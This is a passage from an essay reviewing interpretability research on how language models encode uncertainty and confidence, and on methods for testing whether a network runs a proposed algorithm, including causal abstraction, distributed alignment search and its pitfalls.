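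Zhao and colleagues conclude that the circuit is largely insensitive to whether an answer is correct and may impose high confidence by default. When they substituted other answers in further tests, the circuit responded to the answer in the prompt mostly regardless of whether it was true. But because of how they selected their examples, the high ratings may instead accurately reflect false beliefs. A model that had learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, for example, would also become less confident if someone replaced "Sydney" with "Canberra". Comparing wrong answers the model gives consistently with wrong answers it gives only occasionally would help to distinguish false beliefs from a bias towards high ratings.

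On this evidence, the circuit regulates stated confidence, but it's unclear how much of its signal represents uncertainty. The results rule out a push towards high ratings that is spread evenly over all the connections or comes from a different circuit for each dataset. They don't rule out the cached retrieval that Kumaran and colleagues proposed for Gemma. Zhao and colleagues intervened at the position where the model produces its rating, and any signal that affects the rating has to reach that position by the late layers. So a stored evaluation of the answer and a default push towards high ratings could both influence the same rating.

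## Uncertainty spread over layers without a separate part

When Zhao and colleagues replaced ten components in Qwen, the effects of replacing each one separately added up to more than twice the effect of replacing all ten together. Components whose effects overlap this much may not divide neatly into those that handle uncertainty and those that do something else. Whether such a network has a module for uncertainty depends on how "module" is defined.

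### Three meanings of "modular"

Researchers use the word for at least three arrangements:

- Separate components: one set of heads, neurons or layers carries uncertainty, and another set carries the answer.
- Separate knock-outs: some intervention removes the uncertainty and leaves the answers alone, and another does the reverse.
- Separate directions: the same components carry both quantities, but along different directions in their activations, so a later step can read one without the other.

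A network with two units is enough to show separate directions without separate components. Let a be the strength of the evidence for an answer and u the uncertainty, and suppose the units hold

unit 1 = a + u, unit 2 = a − u

If a is 3 and u is 1, the units hold 4 and 2. A later step can recover a as half their sum and u as half their difference. Setting unit 1 to zero makes both results wrong, giving 1 for a and −1 for u. But subtracting 1 from unit 1 and adding 1 to unit 2 gives 3 and 3, which removes the uncertainty and leaves a at 3.

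Here the directions are separate and can also be knocked out separately, but separate directions don't always allow this. If a later step switched to a safer answer whenever u was high, removing u would also change the answers.

A network can store more quantities than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. For example, two units have room for only two directions at right angles, but a network can store three quantities in them along directions 120° apart. Raising one quantity by 1 then lowers the readings of the other two by 0.5 each. The network can tolerate this interference if the quantities are rarely active together. With thousands of dimensions, the directions can be much closer to right angles, so the interference is smaller.

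Separation is therefore a matter of degree. Herbert Simon made a similar point about complex systems in his 1962 essay "The Architecture of Complexity". He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its parts are weak compared with those inside them.

### Answers and confidence in the same layers

Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for components that handle uncertainty separately from question answering in *SCIURus*. They hypothesised that the circuits that answer a question also supply the information about uncertainty. They tested eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters on five datasets, mostly of factual questions.

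They measured uncertainty with a probe. They sampled 32 answers to each question, calculated the share that were right, and trained the probe to predict that share from the last layer's activations at the end of the question. They then changed the model's activations and checked whether its answers and the probe's output changed together.

One experiment used the same kind of patching as the Space Needle example, but corrupted the subject of each question with zeros instead of noise. If the circuits are shared, restoring a location should bring back the same fraction of the right answer's probability and of the probe's output. For example, if the right answer's probability fell from 0.9 to 0.1 and restoring a location raises it to 0.5, the probe's output should also recover half of what it lost. This prediction explained more than 60% of the variance in most cases, and it did better than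 randomly shuffling the locations in 403 of 414 combinations of question and model.

The match wasn't exact, and the interventions generally affected the probe more than the answers. For the question of who owns Google Street View, restoring the token "Google" made the correct answer, "Google", less likely but raised the probe's confidence. Attention heads in different layers also often carried the two kinds of information to the final token, a limited form of separation by component.

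The test excluded questions whose right answer had a probability of 5% or less. This was reasonable because there was little correctness to restore, but it removed the cases in which a model is confidently wrong. In one such case, about Terence Blanchard's instrument, the researchers suspected that the probe was tracking the computation that led to the model's wrong answer. The remaining questions are a weaker test of whether the probe tracks correctness or how strongly the model favours an answer, right or wrong.

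In two further experiments the researchers removed whole attention or feed-forward blocks by setting their output to zero:

| Intervention | Prediction if circuits are shared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Restore one location | Answer and probe recover by the same fraction | R² above 0.6 in most cases |
| Remove one block | Accuracy falls by as much as the probe's output changes | Median R² of 0.33, better than chance in 36 of 38 cases |
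| Remove a random fifth of the blocks, many times | The same blocks matter for accuracy and for the probe | R² from 0.06 to 0.53, better than chance in 31 of 32 cases |

R² for single blocks ranged from −0.81 to 0.93. A negative value means the prediction did worse than assuming the same accuracy after every removal. The paper's text gives a median of 0.33, but the 38 values in its appendix have a median of about 0.52, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

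Accuracy and the probe's output can change at the same blocks more often than chance predicts simply because both depend on a working network. Llama 2 7B has 32 attention blocks and 32 feed-forward blocks. Suppose that removing either of two feed-forward blocks stopped the model from producing coherent text, and that removing any other block did nothing. Accuracy and the probe's output would then change at the same two blocks. A random shuffle of the feed-forward blocks would have a 1 in 496 chance of matching that pattern, so the result would be highly significant. Teplica and colleagues acknowledge that removing an early or late feed-forward block sometimes does this kind of general damage.

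One of their results suggests that this matters. For Llama 2 13B on one part of ARC, a set of school science questions, the probe's balanced accuracy was 50.1%, about the same as guessing, but the R² for removing single blocks was 0.84. (Balanced accuracy averages the probe's accuracy on the questions the model got right and its accuracy on those the model got wrong.) The probe may still have ranked the questions usefully while putting nearly all of them on the same side of the cut-off, but general damage is a simpler explanation. General damage is less plausible for the patching result, because restoring activations has to bring back information about a particular subject.

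The probe limits what all three experiments can show. The researchers trained it to predict correctness, so its accuracy should fall whenever the model loses the information it needs to answer, even if the model doesn't use that information to judge its own uncertainty. The probe also reads the model before it answers, and in Gemma 3, interventions at that position had no effect on the confidence the model later stated about trivia questions.

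Whole blocks are also a coarse unit. A block that carries answers and uncertainty along different directions would look completely shared, like the two units in the example. *SCIURus* is good evidence against large, separate parts for answering and for predicting correctness in these models, but smaller parts or directions could still be separate.

### Copies, backups and counterweights

Removing one component at a time can also miss a component that matters. Suppose heads A and B each write the same uncertainty signal, and a later step needs only one copy. Removing either head does nothing, and removing both destroys the signal. The same thing happens if B is a backup that stays silent until A is missing:

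| | B's activity in the intact network | Signal without A | Signal without B | Signal without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is a copy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B is a backup | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In either case, a researcher who removed one head at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found backups in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The researchers gave the model prompts that required factual knowledge, such as which sport an athlete plays, and replaced the output of one attention block with its output on other prompts. In their examples, the attention block in layer 20 then contributed more to the model's preferred answer, which partly made up for the loss. Some later feed-forward blocks that had been suppressing that answer now suppressed it less. The model had been trained without dropout, which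 randomly disables parts of a network during training and so might encourage backups.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured self-repair for single heads on ordinary text. They compared how much a head directly adds to the correct token's logit with how far the logit falls when they remove the head. If the head adds 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it overcorrected, and the model did better without the head.

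Some of this repair comes from layer normalisation rather than from other components. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream's final state, so normalisation scales up what is left. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, of which the head contributes 0.5, and normalisation scales up the remaining 9.5 by 2%. The new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair.

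A component that opposes another can also look like its backup. Suppose head A adds 1 to a logit and head C always subtracts 0.6 of whatever A adds. Removing A lowers the logit by 0.4 instead of 1, which looks like a self-repair of 0.6, but C has only stopped subtracting. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much apparent self-repair is opposition of this kind, already present in the intact model. The entropy neuron that counteracted GPT-2's confidence in repeated text could also look like self-repair, since it would become less active if a researcher removed the source of that confidence.

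Some components also act as real backups. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) attributes the repair in GPT-2 XL to heads that suppress the answer less than before, the final normalisation, and larger contributions from other components. With ten heads removed, those other components supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of repair.

To find backups, researchers have to remove the main components first. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested this on GPT-2 Small, in a task where earlier work had identified three main heads and eight backups. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one from the intact model barely picked out the backups, with an AUC of 0.60. Ranking them by how much their importance grew after the main heads were removed raised the AUC to 0.94.

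The clearest sign of overlapping copies of uncertainty information comes from Gemma, where ablating the post-answer position and the last answer token together impaired error detection more than the two separate ablations combined.

Removing random sets of blocks, as Teplica and colleagues did, helps only a little. If a signal has copies A and B in different blocks, and each block has a 20% chance of being absent, removing A matters only in the 20% of trials that also lack B. The measured effect of A would be a fifth of the signal's real effect, or a twenty-fifth if there were three copies. Testing every pair of blocks in Llama 2 7B would take 2,016 combinations, and testing every set of three would take 41,664.

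### Features for doubt and features for error

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, studied Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B using a finer unit than the block. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few directions, or "features", chosen from many thousands. This let them look for separate features inside shared layers.

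They gave the models four-option questions from MMLU and measured uncertainty by the entropy over the options. The quarter of the questions with the lowest entropy counted as confident and the quarter with the highest as uncertain. They then made two comparisons:

1. Among correct answers, which features are more active when the model is uncertain?
2. Among confident answers, which features are more active when the model is wrong?

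In Llama, 700 features responded only to uncertainty, 255 only to error, and 102 to both. To see what the features did, the researchers set them to zero.

Removing a single uncertainty feature lowered Llama's accuracy by as much as 10.2 percentage points. Removing the error features one at a time had almost no effect, lowering accuracy by an average of 0.03 points. Among the features that responded to both uncertainty and error, the researchers selected those whose removal lowered entropy without lowering accuracy. Removing 55 of these together raised Llama's accuracy on new questions from 61.9% to 63.0% and cut its average entropy from 0.824 to 0.205. Removing randomly chosen features that had passed the same screen had almost no effect. Gemma showed the same pattern, though its accuracy rose by only 0.2 points.

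Patel and colleagues conclude that uncertainty and correctness are distinct inside the models, and that the features responding to both make the output worse. The entropy figures make the second conclusion doubtful. The average probability of the top option is at least 1 minus half the average entropy in bits. With those features removed, Llama's entropy was 0.205 in natural-log units, or about 0.30 bits, so its top option had an average probability of at least 85%. Its accuracy was 63%, so it was overconfident by at least 22 percentage points. The features may have been keeping the model's probabilities suitably spread out while slightly reducing its accuracy.

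The evidence that error features are unused is also weak. Removing one feature at a time would have no effect if other features duplicated it. The researchers also tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the error features may have qualified by chance. The category depends heavily on the cut-offs. When the researchers split the questions at the median entropy instead, only 7.5% of Llama's error features stayed in the category, and most of the others moved to the group that responded to both.

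Not all uncertainty features are essential either. The researchers tested 160 in Llama, and 63 passed the screen. Removing those 63 together lowered entropy by 0.38 with little change in accuracy. This comes closer to knocking out uncertainty separately than anything in *SCIURus*, but it reduces the spread of the output, which may differ from the model's estimate of its own reliability.

The two studies are compatible because the same layers can supply both answers and uncertainty even if some features in those layers respond mainly to one of them. The studies also use different measures. A probe trained to predict correctness should use any feature that helps, including those that respond to both answers and uncertainty.

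### Belief states in the residual stream

Both studies look for uncertainty as a separate quantity. A network might instead store a whole probability distribution. Its uncertainty would then be a property of that distribution and might have no direction of its own.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for probability distributions inside small transformers. They generated the training text with hidden Markov models, machines that move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each move. An ideal observer who sees only the tokens keeps a belief state (a probability for each hidden state) and updates it by Bayes' rule after every token. Because the researchers had built the machines, they could calculate the correct belief state for any text.

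With three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle. The corners represent certainty about one state and the centre represents complete ignorance. For a process called Mess3, the belief states that can occur form a fractal. The researchers used linear regression to map the transformer's 64-number final state onto the triangle, and the same fractal appeared. It also appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief state went with which text, the fractal collapsed to a point, so the regression alone had not produced it.

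A linear probe can't recover entropy from a position in this triangle. The entropy is 0 at all three corners, where the observer is certain, and a linear function that is 0 at every corner is 0 everywhere in the triangle. But the entropy at the centre is about 1.58 bits. A researcher who used such a probe could therefore miss uncertainty that the belief state fully specifies, unless the network also stores the entropy elsewhere.

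For a second process, the belief states were spread over several layers. This process emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. For an observer who knows where a group of three begins, the correct next-token probabilities are the same whether the first bit is 0 or 1, because the second bit is random either way. The observer still has to remember the first bit because it helps determine the third.

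This process has 36 distinct belief states. Shai and colleagues couldn't recover their geometry well from any single layer, including the final one, but they could by joining all the layers' activations into one vector. Distances between the recovered points closely matched distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95), but matched differences in next-token probabilities much less closely (R² = 0.31). Their explanation is that a network can discard a distinction before its final layer if the distinction doesn't affect the next token.

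Joining the layers gives the regression many more inputs, so some improvement was inevitable. No block in a transformer reads all the layers of one position at once. Later positions can attend to that position in each layer, so they could gather the information one layer at a time, but the study includes no interventions to test whether they do. The task doesn't require this geometry, since a hand-built transformer solves the three-bit process without representing the belief states linearly.

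If a language model spreads its uncertainty in the same way, a probe on one layer could fail even though the network as a whole has the information.

### Several beliefs in one stream

*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) proposes an algorithm in which attention updates such beliefs. To study how networks store several beliefs at once, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained transformers on five simultaneous processes, using a single token to represent their combined output.

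A network could track these processes jointly or separately. Suppose it assigns probability 0.8 to one coin landing heads and 0.6 to another. If the coins are independent, these two numbers determine the probabilities of all four outcomes: 0.48, 0.32, 0.12 and 0.08. If the coins are correlated, the network needs a third number. For five processes with three dimensions each, joint beliefs vary along 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while separate beliefs need 5 × 2 = 10.

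After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations. The dimensions for different processes were nearly at right angles, so the processes had separate directions within the same 120-dimensional residual stream.

Transformers also seem biased toward this arrangement. Replacing some tokens with random ones made the correct beliefs about the five processes correlated, so representing them separately lost information. The networks still learned separate beliefs early in training and added dimensions later, if at all.

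Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, added a causal test. They trained a transformer on the outputs of two simulated agents that respond to each other, then replaced the part of the residual stream that encoded the belief about one agent with the corresponding part from another sequence. If the network uses these beliefs, its predictions should shift to those of an ideal observer with the substituted belief. The replacement moved the predictions about 98% of the way there, and partial replacements gave intermediate predictions.

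The researchers could therefore change one belief without changing the other, even though both were in the same stream. This didn't work for every process they tried. Their evidence, like that of the two earlier studies, comes from small networks trained on artificial data, where researchers know the correct beliefs in advance. In a language model, they would have to find the directions without knowing the correct beliefs, for instance with distributed alignment search, which looks for directions where interventions have the effects that a proposed algorithm predicts.

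Beliefs are also harder to separate when the network's input leaves out part of the process that generated it. Ehrlich and colleagues trained some transformers on the outputs of both agents and others on the outputs of only one. When both agents are visible, the ideal observer can keep a separate belief about each, which takes 8 dimensions. When one is hidden, the beliefs become entangled and take about 22. The transformers' average also rose, from 16 dimensions to 27. Ordinary text leaves out much of what produced it, so a language model's uncertainties about different things may be more entangled than those of a network whose input leaves nothing out.

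## Testing whether a network runs a proposed algorithm

Ehrlich and colleagues could calculate what each of their swaps should do. With a language model, researchers have to propose an algorithm and then test whether the network runs it. By the standard of causal abstraction, an algorithm describes a network correctly if changing one of the algorithm's variables has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. This formally links the algorithmic and implementational levels.

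In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) place such algorithms at Marr's algorithmic level. They require an algorithm to be faithful to the network's low-level details and warn against "just-so" stories unrelated to the model's internal workings.

### Variables, alignment maps and swaps

Causal abstraction treats both the algorithm and the network as causal models, which are sets of variables with rules for computing some of them from others. Take this algorithm for answering questions:

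1. Find a candidate answer.
2. Compute a confidence in it.
3. If the confidence is above 5, give the candidate answer. Otherwise, say "I don't know".

An alignment map specifies which part of the network corresponds to each variable, and how to translate activations into the variable's values. For example, it might identify confidence with the sum of two units' activations in a certain layer. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network under that map if, for every input and every intervention,

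translation of (network after the intervention) = algorithm after the translated intervention

Researchers mostly use interchange interventions to test whether a network runs a proposed algorithm. They run the network on a base input and a source input, then rerun the base input with one variable set to its value from the source run. They make the same swap in the algorithm, where they can work out the result by hand. The swaps between questions that changed Gemma's stated confidence were a loose version of this test, because researchers replaced a whole activation vector and predicted only whether the rating would rise or fall.

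Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's:

accuracy = matching swaps / all swaps tested

A high score can be misleading if most swaps shouldn't change the output. Suppose a network already answers and declines as the algorithm does. If half of the questions pass the threshold, a random base and source fall on different sides of the threshold half the time, so a swap with no effect would score 50%. If 90% of the questions pass, the two fall on different sides in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of pairs, so the same swap would score 82%.

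### A swap in two dimensions

Suppose a network with two units names capital cities. The base question, about Australia, sets the units to (1, 3), and the source question, about Canada, sets them to (4, 2). In the proposed alignment, the sum of the two values represents confidence and their difference represents the candidate answer.

| Run | State | Sum (confidence) | Difference (candidate) | Algorithm's output |
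|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (1, 3) | 4 | −2, "Canberra" | "I don't know" |
| Source | (4, 2) | 6 | 2, "Ottawa" | "Ottawa" |
| Base with the source's confidence | (2, 4) | 6 | −2, "Canberra" | "Canberra" |

The swapped state has to satisfy x + y = 6 and x − y = −2, so it is (2, 4). If the network answers only when confidence passes a threshold of 5, it should now answer "Canberra", although it would have declined without the swap. If it still declines, later layers don't use the sum the way the proposed algorithm does. If it answers "Ottawa", the sum encodes the answer as well as the confidence. With a threshold of 3, the network would have answered "Canberra" even without the swap, so we would learn little from this pair of questions.

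A researcher who swapped only one unit at a time would miss the variable and wrongly reject the algorithm. Copying the first unit from the source gives (4, 3), with a confidence of 7, which neither run had, and a difference of 1, which no longer means "Canberra". Copying the second gives (1, 2), which lowers the confidence to 3.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a small network that computes "p and q". Its first layer rotates the two inputs by 20°, so each hidden unit mixes both. Swapping one hidden unit's value gives wrong results. If the researchers instead undo the rotation, swap the value of one original input, and rotate back, the network's output matches the algorithm's for every such swap.

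### Distributed alignment search

In a real network nobody knows the right rotation beforehand. Geiger and colleagues find it with distributed alignment search:

1. Freeze the network and write down the algorithm.
2. Choose a layer and decide how many dimensions each variable gets.
3. Rotate the layer's activations, swap the dimensions that belong to one variable, and rotate back.
4. Compare the network's output with the algorithm's, and adjust the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the mismatch.
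5. Repeat over many pairs of inputs, then calculate the accuracy.

In the two-unit example, the search would have to find a 45° rotation to put the sum and the difference on separate axes. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends the method to also learn how many dimensions each variable needs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a general form that allows any invertible map and sets aside some dimensions for activity irrelevant to the algorithm.

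Geiger and colleagues tested the method on a network that received two pairs of objects and had to output "true" if both pairs matched or neither did, and "false" otherwise. The natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. In the network's first layer, the search found an alignment with this algorithm that scored 100%, while the best alignment that used groups of individual units scored 73%. An algorithm that stored the first object scored about 50%, no better than guessing. The researchers computed these scores on the same data they used to fit the rotations, so the scores may be too high.

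In a second experiment, BERT, an early language model from Google, predicted whether one sentence followed from another that differed by a single word. For example, "a man is in a taxi" implies "a man is in a car". The search found a part of layer 9 that behaved exactly like a variable for whether the first word implies the second. Geiger and colleagues then searched for a further rotation within that part and found that they could swap the identity of the first word alone with 97% to 98% accuracy. The part therefore stored the identities of both words, from which later layers could compute the relation. The same test reached only 51% accuracy on the equality network, so that network had computed the equality itself.

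A supposed confidence variable needs the same check, because it might instead encode the topic and the candidate answer. Later layers could use these to decide whether to decline, so swapping both together would look like swapping confidence. If the variable has several dimensions, a further rotation could reveal this. For a single direction, researchers would need pairs of questions on the same topic that differ in confidence.

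As a control, Geiger and colleagues ran the search on networks with random weights, which performed the equality task at chance. The search couldn't raise accuracy in small networks, but accuracy rose as the hidden layer became far larger than the 16-number input. They concluded that the search can't create new behaviour from random structure. Even so, the rise means that when the hidden layer is large enough, the search can find matches that training didn't create.

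### Unrestricted maps fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search usually relies on rotations, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction the test becomes empty. If the map can be any invertible function of each layer's activations, any algorithm for a task fits any network that meets five conditions:

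- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- From every layer, some activation would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units for the algorithm's variables, with at least one unit to spare per layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time:

1. Different inputs give different activations, and there are only countably many of them. The map can therefore relabel the activations so that every new coordinate, taken alone, identifies the whole run.
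2. Any coordinate can then stand for any variable, since a lookup table can translate it into whatever value the variable should have. The spare coordinate preserves information about earlier variables.
3. A swap mixes coordinates from different runs. If no ordinary run produces that mixture, the map is free to translate it back into any activation not yet taken.
4. For each output, uncountably many activations lead to it, so there is always an unused one that makes the network say what the algorithm says.

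The map could relabel the two-unit network's base state (1, 3) as (0, 0) and its source state (4, 2) as (1, 1). Suppose the first new coordinate represents confidence, with 0 meaning 4 and 1 meaning 6. Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (1, 0), which no question produces. The map could translate this into the state (9, −7), if that state makes the network output "Canberra". The swap would then succeed even if the network never compared anything with a threshold, because the map would have combined the source's confidence with the base's answer.

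This proves only that a suitable map exists, and that map might be impossible to learn from limited data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity. In the equality task, rotations worked much worse in the third layer than in the first, as Geiger and colleagues had found, but non-linear maps were nearly perfect in every layer. The conclusion that the two equalities can be found only in early layers therefore depends on the choice of map.

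They also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". Their algorithm had one inner variable, which recorded the order of the names. The two smallest models, with 31 and 70 million parameters, never learned the task, but non-linear maps could still align them with the algorithm. Models of every size aligned perfectly when their weights were random. These networks don't solve the task, so the theorem doesn't cover them. A random network has not learned the algorithm, so its perfect score must come in large part from the map.

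Some of the trained maps failed. For the algorithm that stores the first object, accuracy stayed near 50% even with a non-linear map. Further tests suggested that the network contained the information but that the map was too small to use it.

### Swaps through a dormant pathway

Restricting the map to rotations doesn't remove every problem. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) describes an illusion that can arise when researchers swap activations along a single direction, and reports that it extends to larger subspaces. As Sutter and colleagues summarise it, such a swap can change behaviour by activating a parallel pathway instead of controlling the intended variable.

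Two units are again enough to see how. Suppose the first unit rises and falls with the network's confidence, but no later layer reads it. The second unit is always 0 in normal use, but if it were positive, later layers would give an answer instead of declining. The network's real decision depends on something elsewhere. Let the base state be (1, 0) and the source state (5, 0), and swap along the sum of the coordinates:

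- The base has a sum of 1 and a difference of 1.
- The source has a sum of 5.
- The swapped state has a sum of 5 and a difference of 1, so it is (3, 2).

The network now answers because the swap has set the second unit to 2. This is misleading evidence that confidence lies along the sum. Copying the first unit alone gives (5, 0), which has no effect because the rest of the network doesn't use that unit. Copying the second alone changes nothing because it is 0 in both runs. The sum combines the first unit, which tracks confidence, with the second, which doesn't but can change the output. A search for directions with successful swaps will favour directions like this one.

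Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and others replied that the illusion may come from particular ways of evaluating a swap. They also argued that such an explanation still lets researchers predict and control the model, according to Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. That is a good defence if the aim is to make a model decline more often, but it doesn't show what the network normally uses, because the second unit is never active in normal use. Researchers can look for this illusion by splitting the direction into parts and testing each separately, and by checking whether ordinary inputs ever produce states like (3, 2).

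### Many explanations of one small network

Even when every swap succeeds, a different algorithm might pass the same tests. Méloux and colleagues studied this in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several sequences of simpler operations compute XOR. A network could compute "A or B" and "A and B", then check that the first is true and the second false. It could also compute "A but not B" and "B but not A", then check whether either is true.

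Their first strategy was to look for parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own, and then for ways to interpret each unit in those parts as a logical operation. They found 85 such circuits, averaging about 536 interpretations each. Their second strategy was to start with two candidate algorithms and search for places in the network where swaps matched them perfectly. They found 159 alignments, including perfect ones for both algorithms.

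A unit's activations can be consistent with several interpretations of what it computes. For example, a unit that adds two inputs, A and B, has an activation of 0 when both are false, 1 when only one is true and 2 when both are true. If researchers count every activation above 0.5 as "true", the unit computes "A or B". If they count only activations above 1.5 as "true", it computes "A and B".

These algorithms are rival explanations of how the same network produces its output. They conflict more than the two neural codes that can fit one population of neurons, because those codes concern different variables. But the count of 159 overstates the disagreement, because it includes cases where a single algorithm fits at several places in the network. If a network holds two copies of a variable, both locations can be correct.

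Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because each unit had to serve more purposes.

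XOR is an easy test because it has only four possible inputs, which make 16 pairs of base and source, apart from added noise. Language tasks have far more pairs, and each could rule out some candidates. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale has to show why. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

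A model that gives one of ten confidence ratings can contradict a wrong algorithm in more ways than a model that can only answer or decline, which gives at most one bit of information per swap. For example, first-order and second-order accounts of confidence might both predict that a certain swap makes a model decline, but disagree about whether its rating should fall to 60% or 20%.

### Circuits that change with the analysis settings

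Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, so they choose a cut-off and keep the components and connections that seem most important. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) measured how much this choice affects attribution graphs, the maps of influence between features that Lindsey and colleagues used to study refusals. He built one graph for each of 50 prompts in Gemma-2-2B and 20 in Llama-3.2-1B, then pruned each graph in nine ways, using different combinations of cut-offs for features and connections.

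Two circuits pruned from the same graph had an average overlap of 0.33 in Gemma and 0.35 in Llama, where overlap is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 connections each with an overlap of one third would share 50. Two ordinary analyses would probably differ less, because Parekh paired strict cut-offs for features with loose ones for connections, and the reverse, so that no circuit would simply contain another.

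His remedy is to keep only the connections that survive every setting. The resulting circuits were about one-fortieth the size of the set of connections that survived at least one setting. To test whether these circuits affected the output, he copied in their features' activations from a prompt with a different answer and measured how far the output shifted towards that answer. Over 20 prompts, the average shift was 19.4, compared with 6.8 for the same number of random features. Copying every feature that survived at least one setting gave a shift of 34.2, so the small circuits produced 57% of that shift.

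If a connection appears at several cut-offs, its inclusion doesn't depend on one arbitrary number. The graph could still contain errors, which all nine circuits would inherit. Zhao and colleagues also used a cut-off to find their overconfidence circuits, keeping the top 3,000 connections. Repeating their ablations with the connections that remain under several reasonable cut-offs would show which parts of the result are stable.

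### Restricted maps, new inputs and simpler explanations

The usual response to the theorem of Sutter and colleagues is to allow only rotations. A rotation applies the same operation to every state, so it can't store a separate result for each mixture. This restriction assumes that a network encodes each variable along fixed directions. Transformers partly support that assumption, because their attention and feed-forward blocks begin by multiplying the normalised residual stream by a matrix. A block can therefore pick out a direction in one step, while a more complicated encoding takes further computation to read.

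Some information takes more than one direction to represent. Sutter and colleagues cite studies in which language models arranged the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. Rotations can still work for a circle if a swap replaces the values in the whole plane that contains it. The assumption is a bigger problem when the proposed variable is a curved function of what the network stores.

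Uncertainty can be such a variable. Suppose a network stores only its belief about whether Canberra, Sydney or Melbourne is the capital, as a point in a triangle like those of Shai and colleagues. A swap meant to lower the network's confidence should move the point towards the centre. But the centre lies in a different direction from each corner, so no single direction can lower confidence in all three answers. A search limited to one direction would do badly, as would a linear probe for entropy. An algorithm that treated the whole belief as one variable could pass the test.

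Rotations can also be too permissive. Sutter and colleagues found that rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that even these maps learn part of the task. The dormant pathway also requires only one direction.

Testing the map on new inputs guards against memorisation only if the inputs are different enough. The non-linear maps for Pythia did well on new sentences that reused familiar names, but accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names that hadn't appeared in its training. For confidence, researchers could fit the map on trivia about film stars and test it on ambiguous questions. This would turn the source-invariance test of Lippl and colleagues into a test of cause and effect. The test assumes that the network encodes confidence in the same way for both. If the network uses one direction for obscure facts and another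 for ambiguity, the map will fail even though the network represents both kinds of doubt.

A comparison with random weights makes fewer assumptions. If a type of map scores 95% on a trained model and 93% on the same model with random weights, the high score is weak evidence of what training produced. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer non-linear map scored nearly perfectly at every stage of training, including before it began. The rotation's score rose roughly in step with the model's own performance and came close to perfect only at the end. The researchers say they can't formally justify concluding from this that the model encodes the variable linearly, though they find the conclusion tempting.

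Researchers can also prefer the simplest map or the smallest circuit that works. As the 410-million-parameter model learned the task, maps with one or two layers became sufficient, so training seems to have made the variable easier to extract. But the theory doesn't specify how to weigh simplicity against accuracy. If a rotation scores 90% and a two-layer map 97%, the theory doesn't determine whether the extra seven points reflect the network or the map. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring small circuits didn't single out one explanation in their networks either, and they question whether an explanation should be rejected for a completely different one because it needs one more unit.

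Preferring simplicity also assumes that what is simple for the researcher is simple for the network. Recovering a variable spread over 20 layers from any single layer would require a complicated map, but the network might compute it with small additions to the residual stream. Distributed alignment search in one layer would then favour an algorithm whose variables happen to be available in that layer.

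## Whether the levels can be studied separately

To test whether a network runs a proposed algorithm, researchers have to choose a layer, a kind of map and a set of swaps. Marr's scheme suggests that they could discuss the algorithm without settling such details, because he held that the three levels are "coupled, but only loosely". That phrase, which Pillow (2024), in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*, quotes in order to dispute it, can mean at least three things:

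- Separate study: researchers can investigate one level without investigating the others.
- Separate explanation: a description at one level explains something that the other levels leave out.
- Many realisations: several algorithms can solve one problem, and several kinds of hardware can run one algorithm.

A person can accept one of these and reject another. Sorting has many realisations, including bubble sort and quicksort, so an observer who knows only that a program sorts can't tell which method it uses without looking inside it or timing it. When a list grows from 1,000 items to 10,000, bubble sort takes about 100 times as long, while quicksort typically takes about 13 times as long.

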